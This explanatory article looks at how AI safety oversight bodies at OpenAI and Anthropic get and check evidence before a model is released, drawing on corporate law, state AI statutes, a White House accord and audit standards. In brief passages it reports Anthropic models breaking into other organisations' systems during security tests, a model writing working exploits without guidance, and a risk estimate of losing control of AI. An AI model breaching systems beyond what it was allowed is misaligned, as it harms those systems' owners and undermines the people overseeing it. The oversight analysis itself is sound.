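# What a safety oversight body can demand and check before an AI model is released

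## The bodies that review a release and the documents they are given

A safety oversight body is a committee, trust or board that reviews the safety of a company's AI models but does not build or test them itself. The company that trains a model, called the developer, also runs most of the tests on it, writes up the results, and then decides when to release it to customers or the public. The main reason to give others a say in that decision is that the developer has a lot of money at stake.

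Two companies have described their arrangements in some detail. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release. Anthropic, which makes Claude, divides the work between its board of directors and a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects most of the board. Most members of these bodies have other jobs, and they learn about a new model largely from the company that built it.

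### OpenAI's committee

The committee's first version, in May 2024, was hardly independent. Its members were Sam Altman, the chief executive, three other directors, and five of OpenAI's technical staff, including the chief scientist and the heads of the teams whose work the committee was to review (OpenAI, 2024). Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) set out a new committee with four members, none of them employees: Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leadership would brief them on the safety evaluations for each major release. Together with the full board, they could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

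The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The committee is now part of the Foundation's board. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

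In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the committee could "request delays" until certain protections were in place, and he thought the new agreements mostly confirmed powers it already had. He would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. If it never has, outsiders can't tell whether it had no need to or didn't dare.

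Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, the chief executive or someone he designates, rather than the committee, ordinarily decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the model and recommends safeguards. If the committee hears nothing that worries it, the chief executive's decision stands, so the default favours release.

The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano was joining the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and later worked for the US government on evaluating advanced models. D'Angelo was still a member in August, according to Inside Philanthropy. If Nakasone and Seligman have also kept their seats, the committee has five members. Kolter and Christiano are machine learning researchers, D'Angelo was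 once Facebook's chief technology officer, Nakasone ran US Cyber Command, and Seligman is a lawyer.

That is much more technical skill than most corporate boards have. The members are probably shorter of time than of skill. OpenAI has not announced how many hours the work will take, but Kolter runs a university department, D'Angelo runs a company, and Christiano is keeping his post as a government adviser, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. A researcher with no staff and only a few days to spare may be unable to run a test even when they know which one is needed.

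### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's board has seven seats. On 7 October 2026, shortly before the company sold shares to the public, the pseudonymous LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed who held them. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty. The vacancy left the Trust's directors with three of the six filled seats, one short of a majority, and under the rules then in force the chief executive broke ties.

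The Trust kept its four board seats after the stock market listing, and the founders gained a majority of the vote for the other directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US law requires before a public sale of shares, describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. A company organised by the seven founders holds that share.

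The Trust has five seats, for people with no financial stake in Anthropic. In its 2023 post *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic expected the board, not the trustees, to make the important decisions, and it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day ones. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) was calling the Trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Both descriptions can be true if the check is indirect. Trustees choose most of the board, which oversees management, and they advise management on major decisions.

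Anthropic's Trust had four trustees in October 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is an economist who once led the Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs is an astrophysicist. The fifth trustee had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. In its share filing, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trustees are meant to have. None of the four made a career in AI safety, though Shah has been a trustee since 2023 and Stubbs has spent decades judging other people's data. Of the original trustees, Paul Christiano had the deepest background in AI safety, and he now sits on OpenAI's committee. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust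 looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems about right on this evidence.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), a commentary by a specialist in AI standards, gives the clearest account of who approves a release at Anthropic. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for severe risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that follow from it may go ahead. A safety and risk committee of the board "helps oversee" model safety. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on such a question.

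There is one exception. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the company's risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway. Management writes the report, so its choice of argument determines whether the overseers get a vote. Sharma asks who makes sure that the required approvals come before the company proceeds.

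### Other developers

Other developers have published little about the bodies that review their releases. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to early June. The Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without the consent of executive leadership. It advised Meta to set up a way to audit its safety framework, and it found no published framework or governance structure at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. The Institute campaigns on AI risk and grades severely. It also relied on public documents and company surveys, so Google could have a body with this power that it has not described, though outsiders would find it hard to hold such a body accountable.

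### From training to release

A release follows a rough order, although the steps overlap and developers repeat some of them.

The developer first trains the model on enormous quantities of text and code, then refines it by rewarding desired behaviour. At this stage, the evidence consists of the company's own records of what went into the model, what the engineers changed and what went wrong.

The next stage is internal deployment, meaning use inside the company, which often begins well before any customer sees the model. Engineers may have the model write code or help with research on its successor. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks of this before broad internal use "rather than after". The order matters a lot for some dangers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, the new committee member, put the risk of an irreversible loss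 of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year, and stressed that this was a subjective estimate. The route that worries him most starts with AI systems that automate AI research, and a developer could follow it without releasing anything. A power to delay releases does little about a model that the company already uses internally.

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. A tester might give the model a piece of software and see whether it can break in. According to the Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in 2026, across nearly all the major operating systems and browsers. It also wrote working attacks that exploited them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run.

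Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its protections fail, in order to find weak points. If a model refuses to discuss how to grow a dangerous virus, a red-teamer might pose as a vaccine researcher and ask again in many different ways. Some developers pay outsiders to do this. Meta, for example, rewards people who report flaws, including those related to catastrophic risks. The terms can be confusing because Anthropic's Frontier Red Team also does capability evaluation, such as studying before each release whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks.

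A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm, such as training that teaches the model to refuse, a filter that blocks certain requests, or monitoring that flags suspicious use. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos, in June 2026, it added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its launch announcement. Within days of the release, the US Commerce Department, not Anthropic's board or trustees, stopped the model by ordering its suspension on national security grounds.

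Once the tests are done and the safeguards chosen, the developer assesses the remaining risk. A risk report is its written argument, with evidence, that this risk is acceptable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for such reports, and the board and Trust must sometimes approve them. A reader with no technical training can often see where a report's conclusion depends on its premises. The person with authority to approve the release then signs off or asks for more work first.

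A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The cards for OpenAI's 2024 models GPT-4o and o1-preview covered the results of red-teaming by outsiders, the company's evaluations of severe risks, and the protections it had built in. An overseer who waits for the finished card therefore sees it no earlier than the public does.

### Where the overseers come in

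Company leadership usually briefs OpenAI's committee between the evaluations and the release. For o1, in 2024, the committee reviewed the safety evaluation results and the criteria the company had used to judge whether the model was fit to launch. OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on current and future models and regular contact with its safety teams, so it may hear about a model before the briefing. At Anthropic, the only fixed point that Sharma identifies for the full board and the Trust is the risk report, when it requires their approval.

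By the time an oversight body reviews a release, the model has been trained, tested, and very likely used inside the company. Other people have decided which tests to run, when to stop, and what to put in the summary. It matters who those people are, and that can be hard to establish. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, that July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI disputed this and maintained that the team remained. A committee member could settle the point by asking who ran the tests, whom they report to, and whether that has changed since the last release.

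Most of what the committee hears will be harder to check. When leadership says "the model is safe to release", it is claiming that the tests looked for the right dangers, that the testers tried hard enough to find them, that the safeguards will hold up against people who want to break them, and that nobody left an awkward result out of the briefing. Christiano wrote that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Committee members are closer to the evidence than the rest of the world, but they did not run the tests, so they need to work out which of these claims they can check.

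## What these bodies have a right to see

To check a claim and act on what they find, members of an oversight body need a right to the evidence, a practical way to get it in time, and the power to act on it. A body can have one of these without the others. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but its members have no reason to do so if a bad test result never reaches them. A company director may have a right to see every test log but not know which logs exist.

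People who ask for information without a right to it often get part of an answer. A single member of Congress can't compel a reply, though a congressional committee with subpoena power can. In August 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar led a demand for information from Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions that Anthropic "failed to fully answer", such as which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones. By the end of September Anthropic had reported four incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

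### Company directors

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives their directors stronger rights to information than it gives anyone else who oversees a release. Under section 220(d) of the state's General Corporation Law, a director may examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper.

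In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), that court held that a director can normally see even the company's confidential legal advice. It recognised three exceptions: the parties can agree on limits in advance, a board can openly form a special committee with its own lawyers, and a company can withhold advice from a director who has clearly become its opponent. This makes it hard to argue that test results are too sensitive to share with a director.

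The right has limited practical use. It covers only existing records, so a director can't use it to make the company run a new test. It's unclear how much of the large volume of raw test output it covers, though it would be odd for a court to exclude the evidence behind a release decision. A lawsuit also takes weeks at least, when a release may be days away, and few directors want to sue their own company. The right probably matters most when a director asks for records informally, because both sides know it exists.

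Another rule, Section 141(e), protects directors who don't check for themselves but rely in good faith on company records and on what officers, employees or board committees report to them. It also protects directors who rely on outside experts, if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the expert was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that shareholders can overcome this protection by showing, for example, that the directors didn't really rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent.

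Large companies could hardly run without a rule like Section 141(e), but it determines who is liable, not whether the model is safe. If a director accepts a slide showing that every test came out below the company's danger threshold, the law protects that director well, even if the testers gave up early. The rule also covers directors who rely on an expert they picked themselves, so they lose no protection by getting a second opinion.

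Directors also have a duty to try in good faith to set up a system for reporting problems to the board. The Court of Chancery concluded this in *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Directors breach the duty if they make no attempt to set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

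Shareholders rarely got far with this argument until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In 2015, ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received repeated positive tests for the bacterium. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report such results, and its minutes showed no sign that directors had heard about them. Blue Bell pointed out that managers briefed the board on operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court found that this wasn't enough for a company that sells only ice cream, and let the case go ahead.

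The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the board heard about safety mainly when managers chose to raise it. The court let the claim proceed, and insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

Both rulings came before any trial, so the judges assumed the shareholders' account was true. Bad faith is still hard to prove. But the comparison with an AI developer is fairly close, and a director could reasonably cite Blue Bell when asking for a standing agenda item on model safety, a written rule on which test results managers must report, and minutes that record what the board heard. The weakness of the duty is that courts enforce it after the harm, usually because a shareholder has lost money.

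### Trustees, observers and advisers

People who aren't directors don't get these rights automatically. A trustee, an observer at board meetings or a member of an expert panel has whatever rights an agreement or a company policy grants.

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), outside lawyers who helped draft the trust agreement, describe the trustees' broad power to request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as to keep customer information confidential or to avoid effort that clearly outweighs the benefit. Trustees also get advance notice of some important board actions. The lawyers don't say who decides when the two sides disagree about what is reasonable. The agreement's exact wording matters here, but it was still not public in early October 2026, as loops noted.

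The Trust has two other ways to get information. It owns a share in Anthropic, so it should have the ordinary stockholder's right to inspect records. In 2025, Delaware narrowed that right mostly to formal papers such as minutes and board materials. These would show what management told the directors, but not the underlying test logs.

The trustees' better route is through the directors they elect. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the Trust can generally remove these directors. Trustees who can't get a document can ask one of them to use section 220(d), and can replace a director who won't try. It's less clear whether the director could then share the document with the trustees. Delaware courts have let directors who represent a particular stockholder share information with it, but Anthropic might object that its directors serve the company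 as a whole.

Rights that come from an agreement are also easier to lose. According to Morley and colleagues, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's arrangements in 2023 without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 share filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. The only such power in Anthropic's safety policy is the Trust's power to approve or reject certain risk reports.

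### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI's overseers got some of their rights from state governments. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the company's 2025 reorganisation, and they made safety oversight a condition of letting it go ahead.

Kolter, the safety committee's chair, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the board of the for-profit company that builds the models. O'Brien reports that the California memorandum gives Kolter "full observation rights" at all of the for-profit board's meetings and access to the information that board gets about AI safety decisions. The committee's other three members at the time sat on the company's board, so they had directors' rights there. Both states also obtained a promise that safety and security would come before financial considerations.

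The clause gives Kolter what the for-profit board gets. If managers never tell that board about a failed test, he won't learn about it by attending its meetings. As an observer, he also can't use section 220(d) to inspect the for-profit company's records. He can use it to inspect the Foundation's own files, but those are likely to contain much less about the models.

His committee's power to halt a release makes up for much of this. Members who want to see test logs can hold the release until they get them, so they don't need a court order. Anthropic's trustees can't halt an ordinary release, so the wording of their information rights matters more.

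### The Trust's power to call in a reviewer

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Trust the right to request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, which the company must then arrange. Version 3.2 of its safety policy introduced this right and also required regular briefings of the Trust (Anthropic, 2026).

Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report with almost nothing removed and assess whether it contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether the company's cuts to the public version were justified.

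This is close to a delegated check, in which the overseers choose an expert who reports to them. Here, though, Anthropic draws up the list, and the reviewers examine a document. The policy provides for some follow-up questions but doesn't entitle the reviewers to test the model. A trustee who suspects that the testers didn't try hard enough might get a well-informed opinion about that, but not a new test.

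The board and the Trust may also consider a risk report before its review is complete. Management approves the report, then shares it and the internal feedback on it with the board and the Trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic wants to move towards completing the review first, but it hasn't committed to this. Risk reports come out every three to six months, not with each release. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, and the policy doesn't clearly extend the Trust's power to that analysis.

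As of the August 2026 risk report, the Trust had not used the power. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* both noted this, and Mowshowitz thought the trustees should at least ask for a review next time.

The trustees may have felt they already had outside opinions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had examined part of the February report with access to unpublished material. It judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. That seems a reason to want more review, especially as these reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

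An outside review is compulsory when a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the report omits so much that a reader of the public version couldn't judge its conclusion. The Trust can decide by itself that a report omits that much. Anthropic announced in a share filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The trustees may therefore soon be able to trigger a full review, with published comments, by finding that a report omits too much.

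All of this depends on a policy that Anthropic calls voluntary. The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, but doesn't need the Trust's consent.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Legislators have mostly written disclosure duties to inform governments and the public. Under California's SB 53, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies get the power to verify it. Such laws don't usually require disclosure to a company's own oversight body, but once a company has to prepare a document for a regulator, it can't plausibly tell that body the document doesn't exist.

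| Rule | Who receives it | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The public | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments | The model report by the time of release |
| | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |
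| | The same office | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, in most cases |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public | A safety framework | Published and kept up to date |
| | The state | Critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | An independent auditor | Evidence for an audit of the developer | Every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | A Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards | By the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases |

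California and New York place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), and California can fine up to $1 million per violation. Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

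The California law lets developers cut trade secrets from what they publish, as well as details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe the kind of information they cut and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the uncut information for five years. A director can use the descriptions in the public report to ask for the missing text.

Large developers must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share them with trustees. Anthropic's own policy requires quarterly updates to the board on reported breaches of the policy but doesn't mention the Trust, so the trustees would need to ask for both the reports and the updates.

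The Model Report under the EU's code of practice has the most detail about individual tests. In it, the company must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and include any available reports from outside evaluators. For each relevant test, it must also provide at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These let someone without technical training see what a test was like, though five samples can't show how a model behaves across thousands of runs. A committee could ask for the same samples, or for fifty.

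The code also calls for companies to assign oversight of severe risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and to give the people responsible the resources and information they need. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, and Meta refused. The code helps companies meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which is binding on all of them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching the Act.

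### The White House accord

The newest arrangement puts a board committee at the centre and has no legal force. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. As Mascellino describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
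- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether people fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed

The last item is the valuable one for an overseer. Under the accord, the outside auditor should report to the board committee, so the committee would hear from someone other than management. But the company still hires the auditor. A committee that wanted a delegated check would have to insist on choosing the auditor itself and on receiving the findings before management edited them.

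The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

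It is a little odd that the auditor arrives up to a month before there are standards to audit against. The audit has no deadline, as Stan points out, so the committee could hold its January meeting with no findings from outside the company. Members could still use that meeting to decide what the auditor will examine and who will see the results first.

A company that misses a date faces no penalty under the accord. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also spoke of a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*, 2026). Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and directors at six companies can now quote a public promise when management is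 slow. The accord makes no promise to Anthropic's trustees because they are not a board committee.

### Reasons for withholding

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep safety evidence from the public. Anthropic's policy lists four main reasons for cutting material from a published risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The company's agreement with the Trust adds excessive effort, which usually means too much time when a release is near. Most of these reasons are much weaker when the readers are a small group who have promised confidentiality, as Anthropic's own practice shows.

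Anthropic (2025) cut passages from its first risk report if they could help people misuse a model or were commercially sensitive. METR and an internal review team saw all the cuts, and Anthropic asked both whether they were appropriate. Technical staff more broadly also saw them. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to share the full text of each final report with at least 200 employees, so there seems to be little reason to withhold it from five trustees.

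The risk of misuse is a good reason to limit copies of test results, and sometimes to limit their detail. A member who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs to know how much it helped the testers and how they measured this. The member doesn't need the instructions for making the weapon. An expert with the right background can read the dangerous part on the company's premises and report back to the body.

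Trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse a director information, since directors already have a legal duty to protect them. The exception is a director with a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, launched an app that offers chatbots from several competing developers, so OpenAI might fairly keep a rival's confidential terms, or its own product plans, from him. That would justify leaving him out of the relevant discussion, but not withholding the test results from the whole committee.

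Privacy is a stronger reason to limit access, because some of the best evidence about a released model is real people's conversations with it, and those people didn't agree to let a trustee read what they wrote. The company can usually remove names and identifying details, or let an expert read a sample and describe it, so privacy tends to change the form of the evidence more than it blocks access.

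Legal obligations are the strongest reason for withholding material from an oversight body. A member without a security clearance can't read classified test results, and a contract with a supplier may forbid disclosure. A company can also lose its right to keep legal advice confidential in court if it shows that advice to an observer or an outside reviewer, though the risk is lower with a director. Anthropic reserves the right to cut text on legal grounds even for outside reviewers who see nearly everything else. Overseers can ask which law or contract applies, and whether someone with the right clearance could look on their behalf.

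Lack of time is probably the reason members will hear most often when a company refuses a request. It's a fair reason to turn down a new study three days before launch, but a weak one for withholding a document the company has already written, since sending a file takes minutes. Members can avoid much of the problem by asking weeks ahead, while the tests are still running.

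## What counts as verifying a claim under audit standards

When members of an oversight body get the documents they asked for, they still have to decide how far to believe them. Financial auditors face the same problem. A company's managers write its accounts, investors rely on those accounts, and the auditor has to judge them on evidence that comes mostly from the managers. Auditors follow written standards for doing this, and much of that guidance is useful to someone reading test results for an AI model.

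In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, writes the rules for auditing listed companies. Many other countries use or adapt standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB's standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, is under revision. The IAASB (2026) published a proposed replacement in August and is taking comments until 15 December. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists the final version as due in late 2027, and the existing text stands until then. New Zealand's standard-setter, the External Reporting Board (XRB), reissued that text with a few marked local changes as *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026).

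### Sufficiency, relevance and reliability

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, sufficiency measures the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a serious error is higher, and less when the evidence is good. More of the same weak evidence doesn't help, so ten slides that all summarise one test support a claim no better than one slide does.

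The quality of evidence depends on its relevance and reliability. Relevance is the connection between the evidence and the claim. It depends on whether the auditor's procedure tests the claim directly, when the auditor performs the procedure, and how detailed the information is. A test of an early version of a model may have little relevance to the version that customers will get.

The right check also depends on the kind of error suspected. ISA 500 gives the example of a company's debts to its suppliers. If the auditor suspects that the company has listed debts it doesn't owe, checking the listed debts makes sense. If the auditor suspects that the company has left debts out, checking the list is useless, and the auditor has to look at later payments and unpaid invoices instead. Similarly, a committee member could examine every test in a safety report and learn nothing about the tests missing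 from it.

Reliability is how far the auditor can trust the evidence, given where it came from and how it arrived. The American and international standards share these general rules:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that somebody passes on.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies.
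- Internal records are more reliable when the company has effective controls over them, such as limits on who can change an entry.

ISA 500 also ranks written evidence above spoken evidence, so minutes taken during a meeting count for more than somebody's later account of it.

These rules have exceptions. An outside source may not know enough about the model, which is a common problem with AI because the people who know a model best usually work for the developer. A professor who has spent an afternoon with the model is independent but may be a worse source than the engineer who tested it for a month.

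Outside evidence often reaches the auditor through the company. When it comes in electronic form, AS 1105 requires the auditor to test whether the company has changed it, or to test the company's controls over it. Auditors can also write to the outside party and get a reply directly, which they call confirmation. Similarly, a committee member can email outside evaluators to ask whether the company's copy of their report is the full and final text. This takes no technical skill, though the evaluators may need the company's permission to answer.

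### Statements and data from the company

Auditors ask managers and staff a lot of questions, and the answers count as evidence. Under AS 1105, however, these answers are never enough by themselves to support a conclusion about an important claim. The person answering may have an interest in the answer, or may only be repeating what a subordinate reported. The wording of ISA 500 suggests that an answer can reveal a problem but ordinarily can't establish that there is none. If the head of testing tells a committee that a test went badly, members should probably believe it, but they need to see the results if they hear that every test went well.

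Some auditors of AI companies put more weight on conversation. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 such companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because someone with a million documents gets no more done than someone with none. This view can be consistent with the standards, since an engineer can point the auditor to the document that matters, and the auditor can then read it.

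Auditors also have managers put their most important statements in a signed letter, under the rules in AS 2805 of the *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. Managers state, for example, that they have made all financial records and board minutes available and that there are no unrecorded transactions. The letter adds to the auditor's other work but can't replace it. It is most useful on matters such as management's intentions, where there may be little other evidence.

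If other evidence contradicts one of the managers' signed statements, the auditor has to reconsider whether to rely on the rest. If managers refuse to sign, the auditor can't give a clean opinion and will ordinarily give no opinion or resign. Members of an oversight body who can't get the evidence they need could likewise record in the minutes that they were unable to reach a view, which is more honest than approval and harder for management to ignore.

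Much of an auditor's evidence is data that the company produced, such as a list of sales. Before relying on it, the auditor has to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls meant to ensure them. A developer's table of 40 test results can be accurate in every figure but incomplete if it omits a 41st test in which the model did something alarming. Auditors who check non-financial information count both omissions and wrong numbers as misstatements.

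Under AS 1105, an auditor who examines hand-picked items can't project the results to the rest. Likewise, a few transcripts chosen by the developer may help the oversight body's members understand a test, but they are poor evidence of how the model usually behaves.

### Using an expert

Auditors regularly face questions outside their field, such as the value of a pension liability. The PCAOB's *AS 1210* sets out how they should use a specialist they hire to help. The auditor first checks the specialist's qualifications, experience and reputation, and any ties to the company, such as a job, shares or a family relationship. The two then agree on the work, including who will test the company's data and who will judge its assumptions and methods. The specialist reports to the auditor, who compares the findings with the other evidence and asks for more work if the report rests on weak assumptions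 or contains disclaimers that limit its use.

An auditor can do most of this without being an actuary. Likewise, committee members can ask which data a virologist saw, who supplied it, and whether anything was withheld, even though they can't redo the virologist's analysis.

The rules are stricter for specialists who work for the company. The auditor has to test the company data these specialists used and evaluate their methods and assumptions. The more influence the company has over their judgement, the stronger the evidence the auditor needs. If the auditor's own specialist has little independence from the company, AS 1210 requires the auditor to apply these stricter rules to that specialist too. By this standard, an evaluator whom an AI developer selects, pays and instructs is closer to a company's specialist than to an auditor's, even if the evaluator is publicly described as independent.

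### Reasonable and limited assurance

The strength of an auditor's conclusion depends on how much work the auditor has done to support it. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers checks of information other than past financial results, so it is the closest of these standards to the work of an AI auditor. It provides for two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the checker gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion on whether the information is right. This assurance is high but not a guarantee. For limited assurance, the checker does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement, meaning one serious enough to affect a reader's decision.

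The value of a "nothing came to our attention" conclusion depends on how hard the checker looked. The minimum for limited assurance is low, since the work only has to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". It is enough for the checker to consider how the company prepared the information. For reasonable assurance, the checker must establish that the company's controls over the information are in place, and must do more than ask staff.

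A reviewer who spends a month reading a developer's risk report, with no right to test the model, could probably offer limited assurance at most. Members can ask any reviewer which level of assurance they are giving. A phrase like "we found no evidence of serious risk" can mislead members because it sounds confident but expresses only limited assurance.

### Four grades of checking

Audit standards assume a trained auditor with a staff and several months to do the work. Part-time overseers need something simpler, and the main thing for them to keep track of is who did the checking. Four grades cover most cases:

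- In a **direct check**, members examine the evidence themselves, without needing technical skill. They might read an original test record or write to an outside evaluator for confirmation.
- In a **delegated check**, an expert whom the body has chosen, and who reports to it, examines the evidence.
- In a **consistency check**, members compare the developer's own statements with one another.
- Members take a claim **on trust** when they accept it because the developer says so and have no practical way to check it.

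A direct check verifies only what members examine. A member who reads a test log can verify what it contains, but whether the log is genuine and whether other logs exist are separate claims that may deserve a lower grade.

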